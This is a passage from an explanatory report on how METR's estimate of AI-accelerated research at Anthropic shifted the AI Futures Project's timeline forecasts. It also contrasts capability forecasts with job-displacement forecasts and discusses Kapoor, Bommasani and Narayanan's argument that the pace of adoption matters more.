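### From one laboratory to a forecast

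The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts substantially because of METR's estimate. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in the forecasts. Then *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

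The figure of 1.7 roughly matches crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation reduces an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 1.2, the all-developer figure of 1.4 to 1.3, and an acceleration of 3 to 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues then took their existing model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In the median remaining run, a "superhuman AI researcher" arrives in February 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most aggressive of them gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

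Filtering a model like this is risky when few runs remain. In August, the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November, so filtering would leave fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs. A result that unlikely could mean that the world is on an unusual path, that the model is wrong, or that the estimate is too high, and filtering means assuming the first. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusions, and they warned that they had published quickly.

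Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what METR's estimate implies if it is right. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Compute was not growing any faster, so to double the overall rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to be effectively four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first.

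Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, which fits the acceleration, though METR had warned about such surveys. The calculation from lines of code fits less well, because a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output would make algorithms improve only about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 2.83). Either researchers had sped up much more than the code indicated, AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thought, or these simple formulas leave out something important.

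#### Why a frontier laboratory differs from a factory

Despite these doubts, the AI Futures Project had good reason to take one company so seriously. Changying's automation of a polishing line did not improve other factories' robots, but when Anthropic improves its models, customers in many industries can use them soon afterwards. The closest equivalent in manufacturing would be a leading robot maker that doubled the rate at which its robots improved.

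Selection is also less of a problem because there are few frontier laboratories. Among 10,000 factories, at least one spectacular result is almost certain, even if such results are rare. If each of five laboratories had a 10 percent chance of seeming to double its pace through luck or a quirk of measurement, the chance that at least one would do so is 41 percent. A doubling at one laboratory is therefore real evidence, though it still calls for caution. The forecaster can also look up all five laboratories, which nobody could do for 10,000 factories.

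### Capability forecasts and job forecasts

METR's assessment is relevant to how soon AI will be able to do more kinds of work, but it doesn't measure how quickly employers will use AI or how many jobs they will cut. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which is easy to misread as a forecast that employers will have automated it by then.

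Suppose an occupation employs a million people and, at the start of either 2027 or 2028, AI becomes able to do 40 percent of their work. Employers then adopt it at a steady rate until all of them use it. The table shows gross displacement, in full-time jobs, at the start of 2030.

| AI is able to do the work from | Adoption takes 8 years | Adoption takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
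| 2027 | 150,000 | 60,000 |

With faster progress at the laboratories, 50% more jobs are lost by 2030. The speed of adoption matters more, since it changes the number of jobs lost by a factor of 2.5, and METR's figures don't help us choose between the columns.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Bun had a million automatic checks, so the best evidence of rapid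 progress comes from tasks with verifiable answers, whereas much office work is open-ended.

The main weakness of Kapoor and colleagues' argument is that AI might also speed up organizational change. An AI that could do any white-collar job could also plan a reorganization, retrain staff or run a new company that never had the old procedures. If existing companies were slow to change, that would then protect fewer jobs, because customers could switch to the new ones. The two groups of forecasters disagree mostly about whether such a system is close and how much laws, contracts and the need for customers' trust would still hold it back. The J-curve and the Danish records support Kapoor and colleagues for the AI that firms have used so far, but they are weak evidence about future systems.

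The AI laboratories may be the first place to look for an answer. If METR is right, AI has taken on a large amount of research work at Anthropic and accelerated it. Cotra nevertheless describes the company's human workforce as still growing at about its old rate.
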